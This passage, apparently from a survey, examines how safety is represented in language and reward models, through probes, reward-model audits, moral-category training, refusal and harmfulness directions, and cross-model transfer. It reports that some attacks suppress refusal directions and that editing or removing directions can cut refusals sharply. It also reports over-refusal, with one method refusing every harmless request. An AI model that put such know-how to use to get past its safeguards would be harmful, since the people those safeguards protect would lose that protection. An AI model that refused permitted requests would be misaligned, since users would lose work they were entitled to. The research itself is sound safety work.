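### Controls for a convincing probe

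The most important control is matching topics. Safe and unsafe items should answer the same prompt or differ only in the detail that decides the label, and both should give substantive answers so that a refusal can't reveal the label. A placebo edit, like the one to the unused tool, tests whether the probe responds to the deciding detail or to any change of that type. The labels also have to come from people who agree on them, because otherwise even perfect matching shows only that the probe has learned one benchmark's policy.

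To test the probing procedure itself, a researcher can shuffle the labels and repeat every step, including the choice of layer and penalty. The AUC on new data should then be close to 0.5. A useful variant gives all answers to a question the same random label. If the probe still beats chance, it must be detecting questions that appear in both the training and test data. Jang and colleagues used a related check on a probe for correctness. Adding the probe's direction to the hidden states shifted the models' verdicts about a thousand times as much as adding directions fitted to shuffled labels.

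The new datasets used to test a probe should be absent from its training, because a random split of the same dataset preserves its sources, style and labelling rules. Changing the instruction is an easy extra test for any probe that reads a model's answer to a question. Researchers can go further and change the model. Lee and Kondor transferred safety probes from a Qwen model to a Mistral model without using any labels for the Mistral model, by matching only the parts of the hidden states that the probes can read.

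To test whether a probe works in other languages, researchers should fit it in one language and test it on translations of held-out items. They need to report the AUC separately from the results at a fixed cut-off, because a shift in scores can make the cut-off misclassify items without changing their ranking. Speakers of each language should also check the labels, because translation can change how harmful a sentence is.

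## Audits of reward models

Researchers choose which distinction a probe should detect. Developers build a similar readout into reward models to produce a score, and errors in that score can spread to every model trained on it. Some audits examine the score, and others examine the hidden states, which may carry distinctions missing from the score.

### One score learned from pairs

Huo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Preference Representations*, describe the usual design. A language model reads a prompt together with a reply. A linear readout with weights w then converts the final layer's hidden state at the last token, h, into the reward:

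r = w · h

People choose between replies rather than assigning rewards, so developers relate the choices to rewards with the Bradley-Terry formula, which dates from 1952:

P(people prefer a to b) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_a − r_b))

When two replies have equal rewards, the predicted probability that people prefer either one is 50 percent. The predicted probability that they prefer the higher-reward reply is 73 percent when the rewards differ by 1, and 95 percent when they differ by 3. Training adjusts the whole network to reduce −log P, which makes the choices people made more probable under the model. Du and colleagues used the same loss for their scorer of safe replies, apart from the constant τ.

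The formula uses only the difference between two replies' rewards, so adding the same constant to every reward for one prompt doesn't change its predictions. In this invented example, one person asks about bleach and ammonia, and another asks for an advert for a fake investment fund. Both replies to the second person comply with the request.

| Reply | Reward | Reward after adding 4 to the fraud replies |
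|---|---|---|
| Warning about the gas | 2 | 2 |
| Go-ahead to mix the two | −1 | −1 |
| First fraudulent advert | 1 | 5 |
| Second fraudulent advert | 0 | 4 |

With the original rewards, a cut-off of 1.5 passes the warning and blocks the three unsafe replies. After the change, the predicted preferences are still 95 and 73 percent and the training loss is identical, but both fraudulent adverts outscore the warning. Pairwise data therefore don't determine a reward cut-off that separates safe replies from unsafe ones. This matters for a filter that blocks every reply below a fixed reward, but not for a developer who picks the best of several replies to one prompt. Rewards may be roughly comparable between prompts in practice because one network scores them all, but the loss doesn't require them to be.

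Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, show that a reward of zero means little on its own. They had ten open reward models score every token in their vocabularies as a reply to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The average reward ranged from −30.4 in one model to 16.6 in another, so a reward of −5 would be well above average in the first and well below average in the second. Differences in training methods may explain part of this spread.

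An auditor also can't tell from a single score what lowered it. One of the ten models gave nearly equal scores to a fragment of computer code (−11.43), the word "homosexuals" (−11.31) and a word for sexual violence (−10.68), although the first is useless as an answer, the second names a group of people and the third names a crime. A low reward for a whole reply may likewise reflect danger, rudeness, a factual error or excessive length.

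### A cost model supplies the zero

*Safe RLHF* addresses the first problem by training a separate cost model for harm. Its training data contain people's choices of the more harmful of two replies, along with a label for each reply. The cost c should be high for harmful replies. If s is 1 for a reply labelled unsafe and −1 for one labelled safe, and σ(z) stands for 1 / (1 + e^−z), the loss for one pair is

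loss = −log σ(c_worse − c_better) − log σ(s_worse · c_worse) − log σ(s_better · c_better)

The first term is the Bradley-Terry loss, applied to harm. The other two push the costs of unsafe replies above zero and those of safe replies below it. If the go-ahead has a cost of 2 and the warning a cost of −1, the three terms are 0.05, 0.13 and 0.31, for a total of 0.49. Adding 5 to both costs leaves the first term unchanged but raises the total to 4.07, because the warning is safe but now has a positive cost. With a cost model trained on this loss, developers can train a chat model to earn a high reward while keeping its average cost below a limit.

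The cost model can rank harms as well as label replies safe or unsafe, because it also learns which of two unsafe replies is worse. But it learns this only from replies to the same prompt, so the loss doesn't determine whether publishing stolen health records should get a higher cost than passing on a friend's phone number, as long as both costs are above zero. The choices it learns from are also noisy, as the BeaverTails comparisons showed. The cost is a single number, so it doesn't identify the kind of harm.

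*From Constitutions to Control* (Gaebler, Isley and colleagues, 2026) converted Anthropic's constitution for Claude into 329 criteria, such as facilitating harmful acts or overstating certainty. Language models score a reply on each criterion, and the reward is a weighted sum of the scores. A developer can then see which criterion lowered a reward and change its weight. In experiments with 89 of the criteria, raising the weight on fulfilling requests made the trained models more helpful but also more harmful.

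The quality of the named scores depends on the judges that produce them. In these experiments, each model both scored the criteria and ranked the replies used to set the starting weights, so agreement between its scores and rankings doesn't show that either matches human judgement.

### Six probes on one hidden state

A reward model's hidden state h has thousands of numbers, so it can distinguish answers that receive the same reward. Huo and colleagues tested this with MRMBench, a set of six probing tasks for harmlessness, helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. They froze each reward model and trained a linear classifier on h. The harmlessness task used 12,215 training answers and 1,000 test answers from PKU-SafeRLHF, in an easy version with two classes and a hard one with three.

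Accuracy on the easy harmlessness task ranged from 54.5 to 90.9 percent. The best model, GPM-LLaMA-3.1-8B, started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. A baseline built on the same chat model scored 80.4 percent, so some preference training seems to make harm easier to read from the hidden state.

The lowest scores are weak evidence that a model's hidden states lack information about harm. Two unrelated models, one with 13 billion parameters and one with 2 billion, both scored exactly 54.5 percent, probably because both probes gave every answer the same label and 54.5 percent of the test answers had that label. Huo and colleagues trained each probe for a single pass through the data, so these two may not have converged, and another probe might still detect harm in the same hidden states.

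The hard version was meant to test finer distinctions, with separate classes for harmless, slightly harmful and more harmful answers. The best model still reached 87.3 percent accuracy, and Huo and colleagues conclude that many reward models already capture subtle differences in harm. But only about 8 percent of the training answers are in the middle class. If the test answers have a similar mix, a probe that never chose the middle class could still be right about 92 percent of the time. The "harmful" class also has 5,727 training answers in both versions, although giving slight harms their own class should have made it smaller. Accuracy for each class would show whether the hidden states encode how harmful an answer is or only whether it is harmful.

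The probe's input includes both the question and the answer, so some of its accuracy may come from the question alone, as in Kadadekar's tests on the same dataset.

Huo and colleagues examined two reward models layer by layer and got the best results from the top layer. In guard models and agents, the safety signal was clearest in the middle layers. This difference makes sense because a reward model computes the reward from its top layer's state, so preference training acts directly on that state.

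### Does a readable hidden state lead to a safer model?

Huo and colleagues also tested whether probe accuracy predicts how well a reward model trains other models. They trained ten reward models, starting from two chat models and using five amounts of preference data. They used each one to train the same language model by reinforcement learning and compared the language model's replies before and after training. Probe accuracy on the hard tasks correlated above 0.8 with the trained model's win rate over the original on every dimension, including harmlessness.

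Average accuracy on MRMBench correlated at 0.89 with overall win rates. RewardBench, the benchmark developers most often use to rank reward models, measures how often a model gives the better of two replies a higher score. Its correlation with the win rates was only 0.34.

Ten models are too few to establish that gap. The uncertainty ranges for the two correlations overlap, at roughly 0.59 to 0.97 for MRMBench and −0.37 to 0.80 for RewardBench. The models also differed mainly in size and amount of training data, and more of either could improve both the probe results and the trained model without one improvement causing the other. A stronger test would compare reward models that match in size and amount of data but differ in how well a probe can detect harm from their representations.

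A second method in the same paper is meant to identify which dimension a particular reward depends on. It finds the centres of clusters of hidden states for each of the six tasks, then measures how close a new reply lies to them. A request for instructions on making a pipe bomb lay near the harmlessness centres, which Huo and colleagues take as a sign that the reward relied on harmlessness. But those centres come from PKU-SafeRLHF, while the centres for the other five tasks come from a dataset of ordinary assistant replies. The request could lie near the harmlessness centres simply because PKU-SafeRLHF contains similar requests, so distance doesn't show what the reward was based on. It is still useful in practice, since ignoring rewards for replies far from every centre raised the trained model's win rate from 57.3 to 62.5 percent.

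### Editing the training data by its safety features

Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *SAFER*, looked for more specific features. They trained two reward models, with 1 and 3 billion parameters, on about 102,000 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF and a second safety dataset. A sparse autoencoder then split the hidden states three-quarters of the way through each network into 16,384 features, of which at most 64 were active at once. For each feature, they added up its activity over all the replies people had chosen (A) and all those they had rejected (B), and computed

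contrast = (A − B) / (A + B + C)

C, the average of A + B over all features, keeps rarely active features from getting extreme contrasts. If A is 80, B is 20 and C is 50, the contrast is 0.4. GPT-4o rated the features with the largest contrasts for relevance to safety, and the researchers kept 32 with the top rating.

They used these features to rank the training pairs by how strongly each favours safe behaviour. Then they reversed the human choice in the highest-ranked pairs and trained new reward models on the altered data. The table shows the smaller model's RewardBench accuracy, in percent, after they reversed 5 percent of the pairs.

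| Pairs reversed | Safety | Chat |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92.3 | 89.4 |
| Random | 92.8 | 84.1 |
| Selected by difference in reward | 77.7 | 57.5 |
| Selected by safety features | 71.8 | 91.3 |

Reversing 0.5 percent of the pairs, or about 500, lowered the safety score to 83.1. The features therefore identify pairs that strongly affect safety rankings but have little to do with general chat quality. Selecting pairs by their rewards couldn't separate safety from chat quality, which is good evidence that the hidden states contain more specific information than the reward.

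It is less clear what the features represent. The researchers give refusal of harmful requests as a typical safe feature, and reversing pairs in which people preferred a refusal would teach a model to reward compliance. That alone could lower the safety score. GPT-4o described the top feature as representing content that promotes harm, but its contrast was +0.59, so it was more active in the replies people had chosen. It may respond whenever a reply names a harm, even to refuse or condemn it.

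Cleaning the data had a much smaller effect than corrupting it. Removing the 4 percent of pairs that contributed least to safety raised the safety score from 92.3 to 94.2 in the smaller model and from 94.9 to 96.5 in the larger one. RewardBench has 740 safety pairs, so these gains amount to about 14 and 12 pairs. The researchers tried five removal rates, and 4 percent gave the best result for both models. Selecting the best of five rates makes the gains look larger than a single planned test would.

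### Random directions do nearly as well

A chat model's hidden states may contain most of the information a reward model needs. In *SparseRM*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) froze Google's Gemma-2-9B chat model and used a sparse autoencoder to find 128 features that were active more often in preferred replies and 128 more often active in rejected ones. They projected the hidden state onto these 256 directions and trained a small network on the results, using pairwise comparisons of preferred and rejected replies. With only 1,000 training pairs, the network ranked 94.4 percent of PKU-SafeRLHF test pairs correctly.

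The selected features explain little of this success. They gave 94.4 percent, compared with 93.0 percent for random directions and 94.7 percent for the full hidden state. With about 1,000 test pairs, the selected directions were right on only about 14 more pairs than the random ones. The safety preference must therefore be spread across many directions, or be strong enough that a random sample of directions captures it. The 94.4 percent result does not show that the autoencoder found the model's own safety features.

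The researchers nevertheless argue that the selected directions work better on new kinds of text. They used each readout to filter reply pairs that the chat model had written, then trained the chat model on the remaining pairs. The trained model assigned the safe reply a higher probability in 79.9 percent of test pairs when the filter used the selected directions and 78.7 percent when it used the full hidden state, compared with 78.1 percent without any filter. The difference between the two readouts is also about a dozen pairs. A comparison with random directions here would show whether the selection matters, but the paper reports one only for the earlier test.

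### Which features raise the reward?

Audits of the score itself ask what the reward responds to. Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025), in *SEAL*, studied a small open reward model before and after its developers trained it on about 160,800 pairs of conversations from Anthropic. GPT-4 Turbo labelled each conversation for 19 features, including harmlessness, helpfulness, refusal, eloquence and positive tone. The researchers then fitted

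reward = α + β₁ · feature₁ + β₂ · feature₂ + … + error

Each pair has its own α, which absorbs any constant that the model adds to all rewards for a prompt, so the lack of a fixed zero for rewards does not distort the estimates here. A coefficient β, called a feature imprint, estimates how much a feature raises the reward when the other features stay the same.

The imprint of harmlessness rose from −0.85 before training to 2.09 afterwards. By the Bradley-Terry formula, a gap of 2.09 means an 89 percent preference for the harmless reply if the two replies are otherwise alike. Refusal was a separate feature, so the harmlessness imprint isn't only a reward for refusing, insofar as GPT-4 Turbo can distinguish harmlessness from refusal. The imprint of eloquence fell from 1.40 but was still 0.81 after training, so eloquence can offset part of a harmful reply's disadvantage.

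After training, the model still gave the higher reward to the reply people had rejected in 26 percent of the pairs, down from 43 percent before training. In 8 percent of all pairs, the model's ranking matched people's before training but not after.

Many of these disagreements between the reward model and people may be due to noise in the human choices. GPT-4 Turbo's labels favoured neither reply in 73 percent of all pairs. In the rest, they matched the human choice in 86 percent of the pairs that the reward model ranked as people did both before and after training, but in only 34 percent of the pairs that it ranked the opposite way both times.

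Pairs of BeaverTails workers agreed on 60.9 percent of comparisons. At that rate, even an ideal model can match one person's choices at most 73 percent of the time. The limit comes from solving p² + (1 − p)² = 0.609, where p is the chance that a person makes the more popular choice. If the Anthropic choices are equally noisy, a reward model that matches 74 percent of them is at the limit. It could slightly exceed 73 percent because it was trained on these pairs and may have partly memorised them.

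Revel and colleagues also had a language model rewrite 1 percent of the pairs in a different style while preserving their meaning. The reward model's agreement with the human choices fell from 74 to 71 percent. Of the five features they tracked, only changes in positive tone had a significant effect. When the preferred reply became less positive, the odds that the reward model would switch to the wrong reply rose by 13 percent, and they rose almost as much when the rejected reply became more positive. A reward based only on what a reply advises wouldn't change with its tone.

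### Single words and inherited values

Christian and colleagues compared the ten reward models with human rankings from EloEverything, a website that shows visitors two items, which can be things, people or concepts, and asks which they rank higher. The site had collected 1.8 million comparisons of 7,530 items from 12,515 users. The Kendall correlation between the models' scores and the human ranking averaged 0.29. If there are no ties, a correlation of 0.29 means that a model and the human ranking order 64.5 percent of pairs the same way, compared with 50 percent expected by chance.

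This is a weak test of safety, because a visitor may rank one thing above another for its beauty or importance, and a single word contains no advice that could be harmful. But it shows how far scores can depart from people's values when the input differs from the training data. Several models gave very low rewards to names of minority groups. Christian and colleagues suspect that these names occurred mostly in rejected replies during training, so the models learned to penalise the names along with the abuse. A safety test could miss a nuisance feature like this, because a model that penalises a group's name would often rank replies correctly when the unsafe reply is the one that insults the group.

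A reward model's scores also depend in large part on the pretrained model it is built from. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* reports that reward models built on Llama give higher scores to words about agency, while those built on Gemma give higher scores to words about communion, or connection with others. The difference remained even when the preference data and training procedure were identical. Two reward models can therefore fit the same human choices and still score replies outside those choices differently.

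Reward model scores also match some people's values better than others'. *Reward Model Perspectives* (2025) compared reward models with people's opinions on controversial topics and found poor agreement with several demographic groups. Some models systematically rewarded harmful stereotypes. Some of the gap is unavoidable because a single score for everyone can't fully match groups that disagree, but that doesn't explain a preference for harmful stereotypes.

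### Safety benchmarks and the question asked

The broadest recent audit is by Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026), in *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, first released in May 2026 as *Misaligned by Reward*. They converted existing datasets into pairs of replies and tested 27 models, five of them in depth. The safety test had 1,183 prompts, each with one safe and one unsafe reply, all synthetic. The five models gave the safe reply a higher reward in 84.0 to 92.2 percent of the pairs. Four of the five did worst on discrimination, where two of them scored 76.4 percent. The same four scored at least 90.5 percent on information hazards.

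The five models scored much worse at first on a dataset of moral judgements, but improved when the prompt stated the task. In one part of the dataset, the task is to pick the more pleasant of two situations. The models scored between 42 and 59 percent on the standard test set when the prompt was a fixed general question and each situation was presented as the reply. When the prompt asked for a pleasant situation, accuracy rose to between 69 and 79 percent. On everyday moral judgements, stating the task in the prompt raised one model's accuracy from 39 to nearly 100 percent on properly matched pairs. Ghazaryan and Dönmez therefore attribute the poor results to the test format. A reward measures how well a reply suits its prompt, so a test that never asks for the moral option may not measure moral judgement.

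An overall score can also hide opposite errors. Given pairs of sentences in which one follows a stereotype and the other contradicts it, the reward model Skywork-8B scored the stereotypical sentence higher about 51 percent of the time, which looks almost neutral. But it did so in 64 percent of the pairs about gender and only 43 percent of those about race. Auditors therefore need separate results for each kind of harm to know which ones a reward model detects.

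A reward model's rank on a general benchmark is some guide to its safety. Across 24 models, RewardBench scores correlated with accuracy on the safety test (0.67) and with avoidance of racial stereotypes (0.56). The correlation with avoidance of gender stereotypes was −0.37 but not statistically significant. The models that did well on both RewardBench and avoiding racial stereotypes came largely from the same families, so choosing a reward model by its rank partly means choosing its base model.

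### How one safety score can get 52 and 85 percent

ArmoRM, an 8-billion-parameter reward model, computes 19 scores from the same hidden state and combines them, which should make it easier to audit. In a forum post, one person measured how often each score was higher for the reply that people had chosen. The score labelled "safety" was right in 52 percent of 800 pairs from Anthropic's mixed preference data but in 85 percent of RewardBench pairs.

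The choice of test pairs alone can produce such a gap. Suppose a safety score is right in 90 percent of the pairs where safety decides the human choice. In all other pairs it is right only 42.5 percent of the time, because people often choose the more detailed reply there and detail can look slightly risky. If safety decides 20 percent of the pairs, the score's accuracy is

0.20 × 0.90 + 0.80 × 0.425 = 0.52

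If safety decides 90 percent of the pairs, the same calculation gives 0.85. The score is the same in both tests. Anthropic's data combine choices of the more helpful reply with choices of the less harmful one, and the post didn't record which criterion applied to each pair, so the real proportions are unknown.

This can't fully explain the 85 percent, since RewardBench also includes mathematics. The post reports that the safety score picked the better reply in 81 percent of one set of mathematics pairs, where safety plays no part, so the score must also respond to something else that separates good replies from bad ones. Neither the high accuracy nor the low one shows whether the score's label is correct.

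Overlap with training data could add to the gap. If a model has already seen 20 percent of the test pairs and gets all of them right, and is 81 percent accurate on the rest, it will score about 85 percent. Developers can cause a similar but milder effect, even with no test pairs in the training data, by keeping whichever version of a model does best on the benchmark. Testing on pairs that people wrote after the model's release would remove both effects.

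The post is an illustration rather than firm evidence about ArmoRM, because some of its labels, possibly including the one for safety, may be attached to the wrong scores. It reports scores for "harmlessness" and "engagement", but neither is among the 19 objectives ArmoRM's developers list.

### What a correct ranking establishes

Pairwise accuracy has an advantage over a probe's accuracy on mixed data because both replies in a pair answer the same prompt. If a reward model ranks the safe reply first in 92 percent of pairs, its score must reflect some difference between the replies. To show that the difference is harm, researchers need pairs as closely matched as those for a convincing probe. They also need harmless requests where a refusal is the worse reply, because a model that simply rewards refusals will get those wrong.

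An ideal model could match at most 73 percent of single choices as noisy as the BeaverTails comparisons, so a test on which models reach 90 percent must contain much clearer contrasts. Success on such a test is evidence that the score carries distinctions on which nearly everyone agrees. It is poor evidence that the model ranks harms correctly by severity, because choosing between a safe and an unsafe reply does not require deciding which of two harms is worse. Testing that ranking within a prompt requires pairs of unsafe replies that several people have ranked the same way, while testing it between prompts requires human ratings on a common scale and a model whose scores are comparable between prompts.

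Pairwise accuracy doesn't measure which harms a reward model treats as alike. The model's hidden states could group harms by kind, which a single score can't do, but MRMBench, SAFER and SparseRM tested only whether those states separate better replies from worse ones. Researchers could test whether training on choices between two replies preserves or erodes this structure by comparing the similarities between harms in the hidden states with people's similarity ratings, before and after training.

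## Experiments that change the representation

Probes and similarity scores can't establish whether a model uses a distinction, so researchers test this by changing the representation. If a hidden state's position along some direction determines whether a model treats advice as dangerous, moving the state along that direction should change the model's judgment of the advice but not its performance on other subjects. Moving the state equally far along a random direction should not change the judgment.

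Konrad, Tanyel and Ayvaz, in *Decoded but Unused*, studied why language models change their moral verdict on an event when someone describes it differently. A linear readout could recover the framing from a pretrained model's hidden states, but the framing had no causal effect on that model's verdict. After instruction tuning, the same representation affected the verdict, and its alignment with the direction behind the verdict was 8.4 times larger.

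Interventions can also mislead. A large change can give a hidden state a value that no real text would produce, so a changed answer proves only that the model can respond to the direction. If the answer stays the same, the model may have a second copy of the information elsewhere.

### Typical and marginal wrongs

In psychology, prototype theory holds that people organise a category around central cases and judge other cases by their similarity to these. A robin is a more typical bird than a penguin, and psychologists call this difference in degree graded typicality. Moral categories may work in the same way. Emptying a pensioner's bank account is a central case of cheating, and keeping the extra change after a cashier's mistake is a marginal one.

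Li, Teng and colleagues (2026), in *Representational alignment yields generalizable safety in language models*, tested whether 23 language models preserve such categories by comparing the models' representations with the categories expressed in human moral judgements. The representations should separate cases from opposed categories and, within each category, preserve the order from typical to marginal. Models often failed at both, regardless of their size or whether they had had alignment training. Linhardt and colleagues had found that instruction tuning made some models' grouping of everyday words more human-like, but that improvement evidently doesn't extend to moral categories.

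*Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) seems to disagree, since it reports robust agreement between models' hidden states and human moral perceptions. But it projected the states onto moral axes, which tests whether a distinction can be decoded, while a test of category structure measures how prominent it is. An invented example shows how both results can hold. Suppose a model encodes three actions with two numbers, the first for the subject (money) and the second for wrongness:

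| Action | Before | After stretching the second number 20 times |
|---|---|---|
| Emptying a pensioner's account | (10, 1) | (10, 20) |
| Keeping the extra change | (10, 0.5) | (10, 10) |
| Returning a lost wallet | (10, −1) | (10, −20) |

The second number in each original vector puts the actions in the right order. But the cosine similarity between emptying the account and returning the wallet is 0.98, so this measure barely separates the two opposed actions. After stretching, their similarity is −0.6, while the similarity between the two wrong actions is still 0.95.

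### Training on answers or on categories

Ordinary alignment training rewards a model for giving the right response. In the example, a model could learn to call the first two actions wrong and the third fine without changing the vectors, by giving more weight to the second number when it answers.

Li and colleagues developed a method that trains the vectors instead, which they call representational similarity optimisation. It brings a model's internal representations into line with the categories in human moral judgements and doesn't supervise any generated response. A simple objective of this type is

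loss = average over pairs of (cos(hᵢ, hⱼ) − sᵢⱼ)²

where hᵢ and hⱼ are the representations of two cases and sᵢⱼ is their target similarity. If the targets are 0.8 for the two wrongs, −0.6 for the account and the wallet, and −0.3 for the change and the wallet, the loss is 1.40 before stretching and 0.01 after it. Wynn and colleagues had supplied human similarities to a separate learning algorithm, whereas this training changes the language model's own representation.

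The main experiment compared training on responses with training on categories, using the same 251,334 moral annotations. Training on responses taught the models the intended judgements but left their categories largely unchanged. It also made them more vulnerable in adversarial tests, which present harmful requests in forms meant to get past a model's safety training. Training on categories improved explicit judgements less, but made models of several sizes more robust across benchmarks and types of attack.

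This is the most direct evidence so far that the arrangement of moral categories inside a model affects its safety. Stretching an axis doesn't have to change what a model can decode, so the reason for the effect isn't obvious. Suppose disguising a request lowers the second number by 1.5. Before training, the theft moves from 1 to −0.5 and looks acceptable. If the disguise still lowers the number by only 1.5 after training, the theft moves from 20 to 18.5 and still looks wrong. But if the network also stretches the disguised request, −0.5 becomes −10 and the error remains. Larger distances therefore protect a model only if the shift caused by a disguise doesn't grow in proportion.

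*Mechanistic Origin of Moral Indifference in Language Models* (Li, Teng and Wang, 2026), an earlier paper by three of the same researchers, tested a narrower change. It used a sparse autoencoder to find moral features in Qwen3-8B, then rearranged the relations between these features to match human moral categories. The edited model won 75 percent of pairwise comparisons on Flames, an adversarial benchmark, where 50 percent would mean no difference. This result covers only one model, but it is consistent with the later paper's.

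*BIRD* trains a student network to copy the structure of a teacher's representations, and its results support the more general idea that this structure can transfer behaviour between networks. The method improved robustness in image classifiers, even with teachers 25 times smaller than the student, and safety in language models when combined with training on preferences. Most of the results come from images, so they provide little evidence about moral categories.

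### What the shared annotations leave uncontrolled

Li and colleagues used the same annotations for both methods, so better data for one method can't explain their results. But the methods can still extract different amounts of information from those annotations. Training on answers uses one judgement at a time, while training on similarities can use every pair of cases, and 251,334 cases form about 32 billion pairs. The methods may also change the network by different amounts. Comparing them at matched amounts of change, measured on ordinary text, would show whether the results differ only because one method changed the network less.

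The gap in robustness could arise partly because training on responses disturbs refusals that the model learned earlier more than training on representations does. Training on responses acts directly on the model's outputs, whereas training on representations leaves them unsupervised. This would explain why models became more vulnerable after response training, but not why they improved after category training.

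Two further controls would help explain that improvement. Researchers could train a copy of the model on categories of the same sizes, with the cases assigned at random. If robustness rose as much, the human content of the categories wouldn't be the cause. Researchers could also train a copy on topics, such as money and family, to learn whether any well-organised set of categories has the same effect.

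### Detecting harm and refusing it are separate

People who test chat models often take a refusal to mean that the model detected harm, and compliance to mean that it didn't. *HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined this assumption in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B, using separate directions for harmfulness and refusal. Each direction is the average hidden state for 300 harmful prompts minus the average for 300 harmless ones. The harmfulness direction is computed at the last token of the user's instruction, and the refusal direction at a token in the fixed text between the instruction and the reply. In earlier experiments, removing the refusal direction made models stop refusing harmful prompts, and adding more of it made them refuse harmless ones.

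In Llama, the two directions are most alike around layer 12 and diverge in the late layers. Chua and colleagues projected several groups of prompts onto both directions at layer 27. The three attack groups contain only successful attacks.

| Prompts | Harmfulness direction | Refusal direction |
|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful requests | Active | Active |
| Harmless requests | Inactive | Inactive |
| Attack A | Active | Suppressed |
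| Attack B | Suppressed | Active |
| Attack C | Suppressed | Suppressed |

Compliance is therefore poor evidence that a model missed the harm. Under attack A, the hidden states represented the request as harmful, and the model complied anyway. Under attack B, the refusal direction was active before replies that didn't refuse, so an active refusal direction doesn't guarantee a refusal. Refusals also depend on other representations. Zhong and Li (2026), in *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, changed one of these in Llama's late layers and cut its refusal rate from 97 to 2 percent, although more than half of the resulting replies were incoherent.

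Chua and colleagues also computed both directions from the first 32 tokens of the reply. Under attacks A and B, the states during the reply strongly resembled those for other harmful replies. Under attack C, the resemblance was weaker but still visible. The researchers conclude that a model recognises harmful content while producing it, even when it failed to recognise the request as harmful.

That conclusion may be too strong. They computed the harmfulness direction for replies by contrasting harmful replies with replies to harmless prompts, so the groups differ in subject as well as harm. A successful attack produces text that resembles other harmful replies, so a direction that tracked subject or vocabulary would also detect it. The directions for prompts have the same weakness, because the harmful and harmless prompts came from different datasets. Attack C could seem harmless on both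 directions only because its wording is unusual. Recomputing the directions from matched answers, such as the warning about bleach and the go-ahead, would show how much of the signal comes from harm.

### Training the two directions together

HARC, short for harmfulness-and-refusal coupling, trains a model to activate both directions on harmful input. Let p_harm be the cosine similarity between the hidden state at the last instruction token and the harmfulness direction, and let p_ref be the same measure for refusal at the later token. The losses are

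harmful prompt: max(0, m − p_harm) + max(0, m − p_ref)

harmless prompt: max(0, p_harm) + max(0, p_ref)

where m is the activation that training aims for. If m is 0.5 and an attack gives p_harm = 0.6 and p_ref = 0.1, the loss is 0 + 0.4, and training raises the refusal activation. The same losses apply to the hidden states during replies. Another term trains the model to write refusals to harmful prompts, and a further one penalises changes in its outputs on harmless prompts. The researchers recomputed the directions every 200 steps, because training gradually moves them.

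The table shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded, averaged over four attack types, and the percentage of harmless requests from the XSTest benchmark that the models refused. GPT-4o judged whether the attacks succeeded.

| Version | Llama: attacks succeed | Llama: harmless refused | Qwen: attacks succeed | Qwen: harmless refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 43.0 | 10.9 | 63.2 | 9.1 |
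| Trained on refusal texts | 15.7 | 23.9 | 25.7 | 33.9 |
| Trained on PKU-SafeRLHF preferences | 6.7 | 48.8 | 32.4 | 16.5 |
| Circuit Breakers | 12.0 | 11.3 | 50.9 | 5.7 |
| RepBend | 7.8 | 87.8 | 1.9 | 100.0 |
| HARC | 9.2 | 3.5 | 13.3 | 2.6 |
| HARC with preference training | 1.5 | 10.0 | 26.0 | 5.7 |

Circuit Breakers and RepBend are earlier methods that also change representations. RepBend's version of Qwen withstood nearly every attack but refused every harmless request in the test, so its refusals did not distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. HARC made both Llama and Qwen more robust and reduced their refusals of harmless requests in this test. Their average scores on five tests of general ability hardly changed, going from 66.8 to 67.0 for Llama and from 71.4 to 71.7 for Qwen.

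Training helped much less against one of the four attack types, which the averages don't show. On the other three, success fell from 46 to 3 percent for Llama and from 70 to 6 percent for Qwen. On the hardest type, attack C in the earlier table, it fell only from 35 to 29 percent for Llama and from 42 to 34 percent for Qwen, and the prompts stayed among the harmless ones after training. Chua and colleagues explain that their loss amplifies a signal the model already has, and that this signal is almost absent for these prompts. They suggest including such prompts when computing the directions.

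It is less certain that the coupling itself caused the improvement. The loss penalizes the two directions separately, so it doesn't require refusal to depend on harmfulness. A network could satisfy it by learning to detect harmful prompts in a new way and activating both directions in response. The directions became more alike in the trained layers, which fits the intended mechanism but doesn't prove it. Researchers could test for it by activating only the harmfulness direction in the trained model on harmless prompts and counting refusals.

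The closest comparison to HARC, the version trained on refusal texts, used the same data but also lacked HARC's penalty for changing outputs on harmless prompts. That penalty had the largest weight in HARC's training and could by itself explain why HARC refuses fewer harmless requests than that version. Training on prompts alone or replies alone reduced successful attacks about as much as training on both, and the full method's clearest advantage over those variants was that it refused fewer harmless requests.

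### Moving a direction into another model

If separately trained models share a safety distinction, a direction found in one should work in another once converted to the other's coordinates. Work on facts gives reason to expect this. In *Plato's Key*, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2026) prompted a model with "The capital of Germany is" and replaced its hidden state at "Germany" with another model's state at "France", converted by rotation and rescaling. The model's answer became "Paris". Across 12 base models, such swaps had a median success rate of 41 percent, compared with 55 percent when the replacement came from the same model.

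Lee and Kondor had already moved safety probes between two models, but a probe can transfer without affecting behaviour. In *Activation Space Interventions Can Be Transferred Between Large Language Models*, Oozeer, Nathawani and colleagues transferred interventions, including one that removes backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a trigger sets off. An informal research note, *Do Language Models Share Unsafe Directions in Activation Space?*, combined the safety directions of several models into a common direction and reported that its average cosine similarity with each model's own direction was 0.72. Since 0.72² is 0.52, the common direction accounts for about half of the squared length of a typical model's own direction.

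Poppi, Cappelletti and colleagues (2026), in *Do Models Share Safety Representations?*, moved safety directions from language models to image generators. They averaged the differences between 1,000 safe prompts and unsafe versions of the same scenes. In one pair, the safe prompt describes a man lying still on a pavement, and the unsafe prompt describes a bloodied corpse there. They then fitted a conversion between the two models on 27,000 harmless texts, so the generator's side of the process used no unsafe examples. Finally, they added the converted direction to the generator's hidden states.

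The next table gives the percentage of prompts that led to unsafe images on a benchmark of 4,703 prompts. It also gives the FID, which measures how much a set of generated images differs from a reference set. A lower FID means better images.

| Direction added | Flux1-Schnell: unsafe | Flux1-Schnell: FID | Z-Image-Turbo: unsafe | Z-Image-Turbo: FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.7 | 29.2 | 30.4 | 31.7 |
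| Generator's own | 8.5 | 35.3 | 9.1 | 42.1 |
| From Llama, by rotation | 3.8 | 34.4 | 0.2 | 73.5 |
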